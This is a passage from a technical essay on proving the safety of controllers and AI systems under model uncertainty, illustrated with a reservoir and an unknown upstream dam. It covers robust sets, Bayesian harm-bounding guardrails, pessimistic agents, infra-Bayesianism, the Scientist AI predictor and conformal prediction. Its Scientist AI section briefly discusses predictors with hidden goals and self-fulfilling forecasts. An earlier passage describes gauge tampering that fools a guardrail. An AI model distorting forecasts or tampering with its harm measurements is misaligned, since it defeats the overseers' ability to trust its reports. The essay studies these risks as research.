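After the surge, the controller keeps releasing 0.5 m an hour while ordinary inflow adds at most 0.4 m, so the level falls by at least 0.1 m an hour and drops from 10.0 to 8.5 m within 15 hours. If another surge begins immediately, the controller is already releasing, and the level rises to 9.0, 9.5 and 10.0 m. This cycle can repeat indefinitely. A lower level is also safe, because ordinary inflow can raise it only to 8.4 m before the controller starts releasing. The proof therefore holds for any reservoir that starts at or below 8.5 m.

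The old policy held water at levels up to 9.6 m, so the new one gives up 1.6 m of storage, even in months when the dam does nothing. The new policy also depends on three new assumptions: total inflow never exceeds 1.0 m an hour, surges never last more than three hours, and the gaps between surges are never shorter than 15 hours.

The last one has no margin. After a gap of 14 hours, the level may still be 8.6 m, and the next surge would take it to 10.1 m. A lower threshold would only delay the flood, because each surge could add 1.5 m while each gap removed only 1.4 m.

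Better information could recover some of the lost storage. If the dam's operators told the controller whenever a surge ended, it would know that the next 15 hours would be quiet. In the first of those hours, it could safely hold water at up to 9.5 m, because the level would rise to at most 9.9 m and then drain to 8.5 m over the remaining 14 hours. The safe holding level would then fall by 0.1 m an hour until it was back at 8.0 m. The number of hours since the last surge plays the same role here as the count of departures in the lightning model.

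### Where the sets come from

Physics can supply some limits. An upstream dam can't release more water than it stores, and a river channel can carry only so much before it overflows. These limits hold whatever the dam's operators intend, but they may be so loose that no useful policy is safe in every case they allow. They also cover only the routes that somebody considered, so a limit based on the river channel would miss water arriving through a tunnel from the next valley.

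Experts can often give tighter limits, such as the strongest wind a drone should expect. But their limits reflect only what they know about. The original 0.4 m limit, for example, left out the dam. The dam's operators gave better figures, but those could describe normal practice rather than what the operators would do if the dam were about to fail.

Planners can use data to build a confidence region, a set designed to contain the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99%. Iyengar showed that for several such regions, finding the robust policy takes only modestly more computation than ordinary planning. If the region contains the true probabilities, the policy does at least as well as its calculated worst case, so that worst case is a lower bound on the policy's performance with at least the chosen level of confidence.

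The argument assumes that a single fixed process produced the data and will continue to apply. If the dam stood idle throughout the years on record, the region will exclude surges. More data from those years would only narrow the region and make the engineers more confident in a false limit.

### Sets for systems with unknown equations

Recent methods build sound abstractions from recorded transitions when the system's equations are unknown. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) does this for nonlinear systems using interval Markov decision processes, which give each transition probability a lower and an upper bound. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that needs less memory.

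The method divides the possible states into cells. For each cell and action, it collects the recorded transitions that began there. A recorded outcome applies only to its exact starting point, so the method widens it into a box that would contain the outcome from anywhere in the cell under the same random disturbance. Boxes that lie entirely inside a destination cell count towards the lower limit on the probability of reaching it, and boxes that touch it count towards the upper limit. The method then adds a statistical margin to account for the finite data.

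The stated confidence covers every policy at once, so a planner can search the abstraction for the best policy without invalidating the guarantee. This deals with the part of the optimizer's curse that comes from sampling error.

The width of the boxes comes from a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the difference between two starting states can grow in one step. For the reservoir the constant is 1, because two levels a centimetre apart will still be a centimetre apart an hour later, given the same inflow and release. But if debris jammed the gate at 9.0 m, levels just above and below that point would end up half a metre apart, and the boxes would be far too small.

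*DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) turns this approach into a software tool and lists several sources for the constant, including expert knowledge and worst-case reasoning about equations with unknown parameters. People can also estimate the constant from data, but only with further assumptions about how smoothly the system behaves. DARSY takes its samples from a simulator that it can reset to any state. A real reservoir can't be reset this way, so the guarantee would apply to the simulator. If the simulator left out the dam, the bound would be proved only for a valley without one.

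These methods also assume that random disturbances are independent from one step to the next. The dam's surges violate that assumption because one hour of high inflow makes another more likely.

#### The number of variables

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 20 cells for each variable, four variables need 160,000 cells and ten need about ten trillion. The factored method of Nazeri and colleagues estimates the next value of each variable separately instead of all their combinations. By their formula, this reduces the number of stored probabilities 2,000-fold in the four-variable case. In experiments, the method used up to 23 times less memory than an earlier one and certified probabilities of success up to 25 percentage points higher. It requires the random disturbances to different variables to be independent, so it wouldn't suit a model of two rivers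 that the same storm can flood. The largest system tested was a robot with four state variables.

Learned world models are far larger. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), one latent state has 544 numbers, too many to calculate reachability exactly, so researchers train a neural network to approximate the safety value. This may work well in practice, but an approximate value does not prove that a state is safe.

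Latent models also make it hard to say what belongs in the set. A limit on wind speed has a physical meaning, whereas a small change to one of 544 learned numbers may not correspond to anything that could happen. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, start from the model's prediction, which is a distribution over next states. Their set contains other distributions close to this one, but excludes states that look unlike the training data. They set its size using a statistical method called conformal prediction. The planner looks for actions that work even under the worst prediction in the set.

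In one example, a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The camera can't show how oily the spatula is, so the same movement may serve the egg or flip it over. In tests with a real robot arm, the method reduced failures from 44% to 13% when used as a safety filter, which overrides dangerous actions. When it chose among actions proposed by another policy, the success rate rose from 35% to 70%.

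These improvements are substantial, but they are measured results, not guarantees for every behaviour in the set. Excluding unfamiliar states helps keep the planner from rejecting a safe action because of a predicted outcome that could never happen, but it can also exclude outcomes that are possible. A reservoir model trained on years without surges might treat a surge as impossible and leave it out of the set.

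The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a £59 million programme, *Safeguarded AI*, that funds mathematicians to design languages for writing sound over-approximations of many application domains. ARIA has cancelled a separate part of the programme that was meant to develop the machine learning for a general-purpose system.

### People who might do anything

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people with nondeterminism. The most cautious version would let people do anything physically possible. Unexpected human behaviour could not invalidate a proof that covered all of those actions.

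Guarding against every model in a set may forbid every useful action. Suppose the specification is that nobody in the valley drowns. Releasing water could drown someone if walkers may step into the riverbed at any moment, and holding water could flood the town if the dam's operators may empty their reservoir at any moment. The verifier correctly reports that no policy is safe, but this does not help the controller choose between releasing and holding, even if one is far more dangerous in practice.

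One reply is to limit the specification to something the system controls. For example, engineers could require the gate to stay shut until a siren has sounded for ten minutes, and prove that the controller complies whatever the walkers do. Such specifications are routine in control engineering. But the proof no longer shows that nobody will drown, because a walker might ignore the siren. To prove that, the engineers would have to assume that everyone leaves within ten minutes, which is the kind of assumption about people that failed at Überlingen.

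Engineers can also limit what the system can do. If the gate were so small that its full release barely raised the river, the release couldn't sweep anyone away. But a smaller gate makes it harder to protect the town from a flood. If the maximum release were 0.45 m an hour instead of 0.5, each surge could add 1.65 m and each quiet hour would remove only 0.05 m, so the reservoir would need 33 hours between surges instead of 15.

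A third option is to restrict where the system operates, for instance by fencing off the riverbed. Similarly, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that for models based on physics, the specification can forbid moving the system outside the conditions where the theory is known to be accurate. Somebody still has to maintain the fence, but checking it is much easier than checking the intentions of everyone who might walk along the river.

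These replies suit a controller with one gate in one valley. They are harder to apply to an AI system that gives advice, because its effects depend almost entirely on what people do with the advice. If the set allows every possible reaction to a piece of advice, almost any advice could lead to harm, and a system restricted to advice that nobody could misuse might be unable to give any.

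## Weighing rival models by evidence

Worst-case planning treats every model in an uncertainty set alike, even those that fit the records poorly. Bayesian methods give each model a probability and revise it as evidence comes in. This can make a controller less cautious without ignoring unlikely dangers, but only if one of the models is true.

### Updating and averaging

Suppose the reservoir's engineers consider two world models. The first has no upstream dam, and inflow never exceeds 0.4 m an hour. The second has a dam that starts a surge in any given hour with probability 0.01. The engineers think a dam is unlikely, so they give the second model a prior, or starting probability, of 0.1.

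Bayes' rule multiplies each model's prior by the probability that the model gave to what then happened, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The new probabilities are the posteriors. Suppose 200 hours pass without a surge. The no-dam model gave this a probability of 1, and the dam model gave it 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.134. The dam model's posterior is therefore

0.1 × 0.134 / (0.1 × 0.134 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.015

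The level is now 9.6 m and the controller proposes to hold. Without a dam the level can't pass 10.0 m, but any surge would add at least 0.6 m and cause a flood. The flood risk is zero in one model and 0.01 in the other, so the posterior-weighted average is about 0.00015. If the engineers accept a risk of one in 1,000 an hour, the plan passes. But if the dam exists, the true risk is ten times their limit, and holding at this level in 100 separate hours has a 63% chance of causing at least one flood.

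For somebody who trusts the prior of 0.1, the average gives the right odds for a bet on the next hour. But a prior of 0.01 would have made the average about ten times smaller, and the engineers may have no good reason to prefer one prior to the other. The average also doesn't show that all of the risk depends on the answer to a single question, which a phone call to the next valley might settle.

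### A bound from the most cautious plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for an upper bound on risk that holds even when most of the probability is on the wrong model. They consider a set of models that includes the correct one, without knowing which it is. An average weighted by probability could underestimate the harm, whereas the highest estimate from any model in the set can't be lower than the correct model's estimate. But a large set may include a model that predicts disaster from every action, so the method has to exclude models that fit the evidence too poorly.

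In the formal setting, a system has a possibly infinite list of theories. Each theory gives probabilities for the observations and the probability that a proposed action would cause harm. One theory on the list is true and has a prior probability above zero. Before each action, a guardrail calculates a bound on the probability of harm and blocks the action if the bound is too high. The main result allows each observation to depend on earlier ones, which is necessary for a controller whose actions affect the water level.

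#### Why evidence rarely discredits the true theory

Suppose the dam theory is true. Its prior is 0.1, and the inverse of that is 10. A quiet hour lowers the posterior slightly, which raises the inverse to 10.09. A surge proves that the dam exists, so the posterior becomes 1 and so does the inverse. The expected inverse after one hour is

0.99 × 10.09 + 0.01 × 1 = 10

which is where it started. Whatever the theories are, the inverse posterior of the true one never rises on average. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare it to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could buy the share, wait for that price and make a profit on average. The chance must therefore be 5% or less.

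With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. For the dam theory and δ = 0.05, that floor is 0.005. The posterior would fall below it after 309 quiet hours from the start. If the theory is true, a quiet start that long has probability 0.99³⁰⁹, or about 4.5%, which is within the 5% allowed.

#### The plausible set and the harm bound

The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds at all times and for every proposed action:

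true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory in the set

At the reservoir, the cut-off α must be below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. After 200 quiet hours the dam theory's posterior is still 0.015, so it stays in the set. The bound on the risk of holding at 9.6 m is therefore 0.01, and the guardrail blocks the plan that the average would have allowed. With a cut-off just under 0.005, the bound stays at 0.01 until about the 309th quiet hour, when the theory leaves the set and the bound drops to zero.

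The cut-off depends on the prior of the true theory, but nobody knows which theory that is. If the engineers had given the dam a prior of 0.001, the cut-off would have had to be below 0.00005. They could choose a very low cut-off to be safe, but this would let in more far-fetched theories, some of which will predict harm from harmless actions.

The method can also help with faulty records of harm. Suppose one theory defines a flood as water above 10 m, and another defines it as a gauge reading above 10 m. While the gauge works, both theories make the same predictions, so the evidence doesn't change their relative weights, and a low enough cut-off keeps both. If the first theory also classes tampering with the gauge as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the false readings would count as evidence for the wrong theory.

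#### The exploding bandit

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. This bandit had ten options, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list of ten yes-or-no values determined which features added to the reward, so there were 1,024 possible theories, all with the same prior. If a reward exceeded a set threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so earning more conflicted with staying safe. Episodes lasted at most 25 rounds, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

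The cautious guardrail rejected almost every action when the cut-off was near zero, so there were few explosions and little reward. When the cut-off was near one, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At cut-offs in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when the permitted risk was 10% per action, since 25 actions at that risk carry a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

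This is weak support for the method in practice. Each theory's prior was 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee needs a cut-off below about 0.00005, and the guardrail allowed very little at cut-offs that low. The test also favored averaging, because the researchers drew the hidden list from the same prior that the agent used, whereas the dam at the reservoir isn't drawn from a known distribution.

### When no theory contains the real cause

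The harm bound relies on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the system considers. An unlisted theory has a prior of zero, so no positive cut-off can be below δ times its prior. If the engineers had considered only models with a maximum inflow of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 m an hour, every model would have assigned zero risk to holding at 9.6 m, and the theorem would not have applied.

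A nearly correct theory may not be enough for safety. Suppose the dam releases water only in spring, but the engineers' dam theory treats surges as equally likely all year. After 2,000 quiet hours in summer and autumn, that theory's posterior is about two in ten billion. The guardrail has dropped the theory well before then, and it lets the controller keep the reservoir full into the spring. The lower bound on the posterior doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to the true theory, which was not on the list.

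*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems that agents face as part of the world they reason about, notes that losing realizability harms predictions less than actions. A Bayesian learner's total prediction error, measured on a logarithmic scale, exceeds that of any single hypothesis by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior probability, even if every hypothesis is false. For the dam theory, this limit is about 2.3, however long the forecasting continues. The first surge in spring refutes the no-dam theory and the forecasts recover at once, but by then the surge has flooded the reservoir. Existing proofs that an agent's actions are close to optimal, unlike the bound on prediction error, require realizability.

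When observations are independent and no theory is true, the posterior usually settles on the theories that predict the data best on average. These may still be badly wrong about rare events. If two false theories are equally good, the posterior may not settle at all. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a learner that considers only two biased ones. If one lands heads 60% of the time and the other 40%, each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, a difference of 100 between heads and tails is ordinary, and it gives odds of more than 10¹⁷ to one in favour of one of the false theories. Later tosses will repeatedly change which theory is favoured, with similar confidence each time.

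### Acting on the worst plausible model

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent designed to avoid harms its designers never described. The agent adds world models to a set, starting with the most probable, until their combined posterior probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

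An agent that judges actions by their worst-case value would rarely try anything new, so it can hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human operator. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors and calculates how well the mentor would do. It defers if the mentor's calculated value beats its own worst-case value by a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero whatever it does.

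Suppose the reservoir has never passed 10 m, and a second model matches the true one until the level first passes 10 m, after which all reward stops permanently. Nothing observed so far can distinguish the two, so the second model's posterior remains a fixed fraction of the true model's. If β is high enough, the second model stays among those the agent considers. Any action that takes the level past 10 m then has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or calls the operator.

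Nobody had to tell the agent about the 10 m limit. There is a similar twin for every event that is simple enough for the agent's models to recognise. If w is the prior of the twin for some event, the agent never causes that event for the first time, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / w

For w = 0.001, a 95% guarantee requires β = 0.99995. The guarantee covers helpful novelties as well as harmful ones, so the agent would also avoid opening an emergency gate for the first time, though the mentor could still open it. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while the probability of deferring falls towards zero. Both results concern the long run, with no date by which they hold.

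The agent's designers no longer have to list every harm, but the true environment must still be among the agent's models. Deferring to an operator might help when the models omit a cause, since an operator who knows about the spring releases could lower the reservoir in time. However, the agent uses the same models, which omit the dam, to decide when to ask, so it may not ask after a long quiet autumn.

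### Larger hypothesis classes

An obvious response to a missing cause is to consider more causes. Cohen and Hutter make realizability a mild assumption by letting the agent's models include every probabilistic environment that a computer program could describe, such as one with a dam that releases water only in spring.

The drawback is that nobody can compute the posterior. A larger class also spreads the prior more thinly. A common prior halves a program's probability for each extra bit in its description, so a theory that takes 30 more bits to write down starts out about a billion times less probable. A guardrail of the kind Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose would need a cut-off about a billion times lower to be sure of keeping that theory, and would then also keep a great many strange theories.

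Even an enormous class of models may not contain the true one. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel point out that the world contains the learner and may contain other systems that are more complex. A learner can't run an exact model that needs more computation than it has. They conclude that realizability, the assumption that the class contains the true model, is usually only a toy assumption for advanced AI.

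### Hypotheses that leave things open

In infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel propose, a hypothesis doesn't have to describe the world completely. It can specify a single property, such as "every other digit is 0", and leave the remaining digits open. Formally, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. As in other worst-case planning, the agent judges each policy by the worst distribution in the set. For example, a hypothesis about the reservoir might be that surges last at most three hours and come at least 15 hours apart, on any schedule and for any reason. This hypothesis covers the dam that releases water only in spring, even though nobody thought of that dam.

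An infra-Bayesian agent can put prior probabilities on several uncertainty sets and learn which one fits, unlike a planner with one fixed set. The hard part is updating a set after an observation. Kosoy and Appel illustrate this with a game in which the agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". The reward follows one of two rules, and the agent has no probabilities for them. Under the first rule, the agent earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. Under the second, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever the agent says, but if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

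Saying "tails" every time guarantees an expected reward of 0.5, because it averages 0.5 under the first rule and 0.75 under the second. Saying what the coin shows averages 1 under the first rule but only 0.25 under the second. If the coin has landed heads and the agent considers only what can still happen, each answer earns 1 under one rule and 0 under the other, so the agent has no reason to follow its best plan. The infra-Bayesian update fixes this by recording, for each rule, the expected reward from the branch where the coin landed tails. Adding those amounts back makes "tails" the better answer again.

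In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent. In one test, the agent repeatedly chose between an option that gave a reward 70% of the time and one that gave a reward 30% of the time, without knowing which was which. In a risky world, the option that gave rewards more often also had some chance of losing the agent 1,000 points; in a safe world, it did not. The infra-Bayesian agent had no probabilities for whether the world was safe or risky. The ordinary Bayesian agents in the table always chose the option with the highest expected reward. Regret is how many fewer points an agent earns than the best policy would earn if the true world were known.

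| Worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent matched a Bayesian agent with the right prior and did far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to about a hundred times as much regret as the Bayesian agent had. But both agents had the risky world among their hypotheses from the start, so the experiment tested a bad prior rather than a missing cause. The program also handles only small problems without changing states, so it can't model a reservoir whose level changes every hour.

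As with a fixed uncertainty set, the truth must lie inside one of the sets. This requirement is weaker than ordinary realizability but still substantial.

### Scientist AI

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a neural network to approximate a Bayesian posterior over a very large class of theories. The design, called Scientist AI, is meant to be a predictor that people can trust to assess the actions of other AI systems. Its training must therefore not give it goals of its own, because it might then distort its answers to bring about the outcomes it prefers.

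The predictor estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language, mathematics or code is true. Its training data distinguish established facts from claims. For instance, if an old survey states that there is no dam above the reservoir, the data record that the surveyor wrote this. The statement that there is no dam is separate and has its own probability. A second component, the Explainer, suggests statements that could account for the evidence, and the predictor estimates how likely each is to be true. In principle, this allows the model to include causes that nobody has listed.

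#### Training that ignores consequences

Forecasts can change the outcomes they predict. If developers kept whichever version of a predictor had the best record after release, they would be selecting partly for self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues therefore require training to be consequence-invariant. Training uses a fixed dataset, and no part of the process may reward or select a predictor for the effects of its released predictions. The predictor still learns to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers.

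The formal version considers ways of swapping future outcomes that leave the past and the prior unchanged, and requires training to treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. In one example, a marker moves left or right along a line at random, and the published forecast influences the direction. Swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged. A predictor that respects this symmetry can't steer the marker towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer towards −5 in the same way. It could still steer towards zero, because the swap leaves zero in place. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has.

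#### The guardrail and the safety bound

Before releasing an answer, the system uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without its release. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount. For example, an increase in the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.01 raises the log-odds by about 2.3. This rule assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which is doubtful for a flood warning.

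The predictor is also the judge of its own answers here, so the main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous one. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, releasing its answers would raise the log-odds of the harm above a second limit, which covers the whole period of use. The theorem states that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when randomly initialized networks are sorted into narrow bands by their score on the training objective. C is an upper bound on how many times more common training can make dangerous predictors within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

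The authors acknowledge that the proof, which takes a few lines, is simple algebra given the assumption about C. The safety case therefore depends on whether R and C are both small. The authors argue that R is small because serious harm would need many coordinated errors. A chatbot that gradually damaged the mental health of 100 users might need to get 100 dangerous messages per user past the guardrail. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and its weak point is the assumption of independence, because one mistaken belief can cause thousands of matching errors, just as a model without the dam is wrong about every surge. For C, they argue that training with no information about consequences would not favour dangerous predictors, which is plausible but unproved.

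Neither C nor R can be calculated in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar scores, but failing to find any wouldn't confirm it. A simpler fallback result doesn't need C or R. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the true posterior, and the system is then safe if a guardrail based on that posterior would be safe. But this result covers only the end point of training.

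#### Objections and open questions

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues respond to the objection that a capable enough network might develop hidden goals even if nobody rewards them. They reply that acting on such goals would still require the coordinated errors that the theorem treats as rare. Another objection is that a forecast may have no stable value once people react to it. In their design, the predictor treats its released forecast as an intervention, and separate, auditable code chooses among the forecasts that would remain true. They concede that the latent knowledge problem is only partly solved, because a network may represent things it never puts into words.

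They leave out deliberate misuse, interactions among several predictors, and the safety of agents built around the predictor. They specify what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve but give no algorithm for it. They also assume that many answers, each acceptable alone, don't add up to an unacceptable risk.

The design also requires realizability, meaning that the class must contain at least one correct causal model. The authors defend this assumption by pointing out that language and code can express every known scientific theory. Kosoy and Appel's objection still applies, because a model that can be written down may be impossible to run. A correct model in the class may also have very little weight after training on finite data.

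This matters because the theorem measures danger by the posterior rather than by the real world. If the records contain no trace of the upstream dam, the posterior may assign almost no probability to the dam. A predictor that matches the posterior perfectly would then count as safe, and its guardrail would let the controller hold water at 9.6 m. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues state that their theorems don't establish whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards.

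## Statistical bounds from observed outcomes

The guarantees described so far hold only if the real environment matches a model or belongs to a set of models. Engineers can also bound a controller's failure rate without a model, by counting how often it has failed. Such a bound can account for an upstream dam that nobody has heard of, because the dam's surges affect the recorded outcomes whether or not any model includes them. The main requirement is that future conditions resemble the recorded ones.

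### The rule of three

Suppose a controller runs for N hours without a flood, and each hour independently has the same unknown probability p of a flood. The chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

If the failure probability p were 3/N, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent trials would be about 5%, and for any higher p it would be lower. Concluding from a clean record that p is at most 3/N is therefore a method that gives a wrong bound at most 5% of the time, which statisticians call 95% confidence. Unlike a bound based on a posterior, this bound needs no prior.

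*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication. After 100 operations without one, a surgeon can rule out only complication rates above 3%.

Showing that floods are rare requires a very long record. To support a claim that the flood rate is at most one per million hours, the controller must run for three million hours without a flood, which would take about 342 years at one reservoir. A single flood in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

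Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to a RAND Corporation figure quoted in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. *Driving to Safety*, the RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

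Pooling records from many sites gathers evidence faster than observing one site, but the resulting bound covers only the average site. If 342 reservoirs each go one year without a flood, their average flood rate is at most one flood per million hours, with 95% confidence. If only one of those reservoirs lies below a dam, there is only one year of evidence about that reservoir, which can't rule out a rate of three floods a year.

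The formula also assumes that every hour is an independent test. If surges come with storms, a thousand hours without a flood in a dry summer are poor evidence about the autumn. It would be safer to count storms, and 60 storms without a flood support an upper limit of 5% on the probability of a flood in each storm. Strictly, the count should restart after any change to the controller.

### Conformal prediction

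A count of floods treats an hour that ended at 6 m the same as one that ended at 9.99 m. Conformal prediction uses more of the data. It measures how wrong a model's predictions were and turns those errors into a margin for later predictions:

1. Collect k calibration runs that played no part in training the model, and record its error in each.
2. Choose an acceptable probability of a miss, δ. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
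3. Widen every later prediction by that error.

For example, suppose a learned model forecasts the reservoir's level an hour ahead. In 99 calibration hours, the level exceeded the forecast by at most 0.3 m. For δ = 1%, the formula gives position 99, which is the largest error, so the engineers add 0.3 m to each forecast. A forecast of 9.6 m becomes an upper limit of 9.9 m. The guarantee is

P(new error ≤ margin) ≥ 1 − δ

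The bound relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration runs and the new run is equally likely. With 99 calibration runs, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 1% chance of being the largest. With 98 calibration runs, that chance would be 1 in 99, slightly more than 1%, so 99% coverage needs at least 99 runs.

Exchangeability is weaker than independence. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, because each card dealt changes which ones remain. Consecutive hours of a storm are not exchangeable with a later dry hour, so the engineers should draw their calibration hours at random from conditions like those in which they will use the forecasts.

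The guarantee holds even for an inaccurate model, which gets a wider margin. If one of the 99 hours had included a surge, the largest error might have been 0.8 m, and the margin would have accounted for the effect of a dam that nobody knew about.

The 99% is an average over possible sets of calibration data, and a particular set may give lower coverage. If future errors will exceed the margin more than 3% of the time, all 99 calibration errors must have fallen in the lowest 97% of the error distribution. The chance of that is at most 0.97⁹⁹, or about 5%. So 99 runs give 95% confidence in only 97% coverage, consistent with the rule of three. For 95% confidence in 99% coverage, the engineers need 299 runs.

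### Planning with the widened predictions

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, applied this method to robots and cars moving among pedestrians. A neural network predicts where each pedestrian will walk, and conformal prediction puts a circle around each predicted position. The planner must keep its safety distance from every point in each circle. Similarly, a planner at the reservoir would reject any plan whose forecast plus margin exceeds 10 m.

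Each step of a plan adds a chance of a miss, so Lindemann and colleagues divide the accepted risk equally among the steps. For a total risk of 5% over 30 steps, each step gets a risk of one in 600, which requires at least 599 calibration runs. A 24-hour reservoir plan with hourly steps and a total risk of 1% would need 2,399 runs. Later methods often score each run by its largest error at any step, so one margin covers the whole run and 99 runs are again enough for a total risk of 1%.

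In a driving simulator, the researchers calibrated the circles on 1,500 recordings of pedestrians at an intersection. The car broke its safety distance in one of 100 test runs, within the target of at most five. The proof does not strictly cover this test, because the runs lasted 60 steps but the circles were calibrated for 30, and the planner could relax the distance rule when it would otherwise have had no valid plan.

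### Average coverage and rare situations

Suppose the dam causes surges in six of every 1,000 hours, and the engineers' 999 calibration hours include six with surges. For 99% coverage, they use the 990th smallest error as the margin. The nine larger errors include all six surges, so the margin is too small to cover any of them. The widened forecasts will be right in about 99% of hours, which meets the coverage target, but they will be wrong whenever the dam releases water.

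The engineers could calibrate surge hours separately, but only if they knew about the dam and could detect its releases. Collecting 99 surge hours would also take nearly two years. They also can't guarantee the same coverage in every possible situation. Dolgov notes in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) that coverage for each value of a feature, such as the distance to an object, can be achieved only in weaker forms.

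Model exploitation can also break the guarantee. A forecast that the planner picked for its low predicted peak is not exchangeable with ordinary calibration forecasts. The engineers could calibrate on plans the planner chose, but the resulting margin would change which plans it chooses.

### When a new policy changes the data

Lindemann and colleagues assume that the car's actions don't affect how pedestrians walk, but people may step back from a fast car or cross in front of a slow one. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny (2025) points out that when a planner changes its behaviour to allow for uncertainty, it can cause others to change theirs. For example, if a controller keeps the reservoir lower to leave a wider margin, the dam's operators may release more water into it.

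Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, start with a margin wide enough to be safe and reduce it in rounds. In each round, they measure the errors under the current policy and add an allowance for how others might react to the next one:

new margin = error quantile under the current policy + κ × change in margin

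Here κ limits how much the errors can grow for each unit of change in the margin. Suppose the reservoir's margin is 1.0 m, the measured quantile is 0.4 m and κ is 0.5. The formula gives a new margin of 0.6 m, which is the measured 0.4 m plus half of the reduction from 1.0 m to 0.6 m. Reducing the margin to 0.4 m would be unsafe, because the dam's operators might react to the change.

In one test, a simulated car passed a pedestrian who moved away from it, a reaction the researchers had deliberately left out of the prediction model. Each round had 1,000 runs, and they aimed to keep the pedestrian's whole path inside the predicted region in 90% of them. With the allowance, coverage stayed at the target while the margin shrank and settled. When they recalibrated every round without the allowance, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the margin had settled.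 Coverage was also near zero when they kept the first calibration throughout.

A path can leave the predicted region without causing a collision. In a second test, a simulated quadcopter flew among five others, and all the methods avoided collisions in every run. The researchers attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had also learned to avoid collisions. Their method reduced the margin from 8 m to about 1 m and made the most progress towards the goal.

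The proof assumes that the first policy is safe and that there is a known limit on how sharply others can react. Dam operators who ignored small changes but emptied their reservoir once the downstream water level fell below 8 m would violate the second assumption. The proof that the margin settles also requires κ to be below one third. The quadcopter test used 0.6, so the margin settled there without a guarantee. Each round also has up to a 5% chance of relying on unlucky calibration data, so over 20 rounds the proof supports only about a 36% chance that every round's guarantee was valid.

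### Adjusting for a shift

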